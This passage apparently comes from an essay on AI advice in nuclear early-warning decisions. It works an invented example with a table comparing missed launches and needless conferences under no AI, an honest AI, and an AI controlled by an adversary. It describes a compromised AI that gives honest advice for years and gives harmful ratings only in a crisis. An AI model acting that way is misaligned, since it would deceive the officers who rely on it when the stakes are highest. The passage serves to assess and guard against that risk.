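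The example of the invented officers can show when withholding advice is worthwhile. Suppose the sensors are right, although nobody can be sure that night. An officer without AI advice fails to convene a conference after 15 of 100 real launches and convenes one on 5 of 100 quiet nights. The watch officer receives AI advice. An honest AI gives a high rating to 90% of real launches and 5% of quiet nights. An adversary who controlled the AI would always give the more harmful rating.

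| | Missed launches per 100 | Needless conferences per 100 quiet nights |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 15 | 5 |
| Honest AI | 7.5 | 2 |
| AI controlled by an adversary | 30 | 20 |

If the probability that an adversary controls the AI is below about 17%, the advice reduces both missed launches and needless conferences on average. Above one third, it increases both. In between, it reduces missed launches but increases needless conferences, so whether the advice helps overall depends on how much worse a missed launch is than a needless conference.

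These thresholds come from made-up numbers, but the method would work with real ones. The calculation should use the probability for a crisis, which may be much higher than for an ordinary night, because an adversary with access to the AI would probably save that access for when it mattered most. Years of honest advice would then be little evidence that the AI's advice was honest on the night of an attack.

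The procedures also have different drawbacks. An unexposed team that decides alone loses everything the AI could have contributed, and a short list of messages leaves out the reasons behind a rating. Recording a judgment first only delays the advice, but it takes time and can make people reject good advice because they have already committed themselves. A command could reduce this resistance by having the officer record a probability instead of a verdict, since he can move from 10% to 30% without admitting he was wrong.
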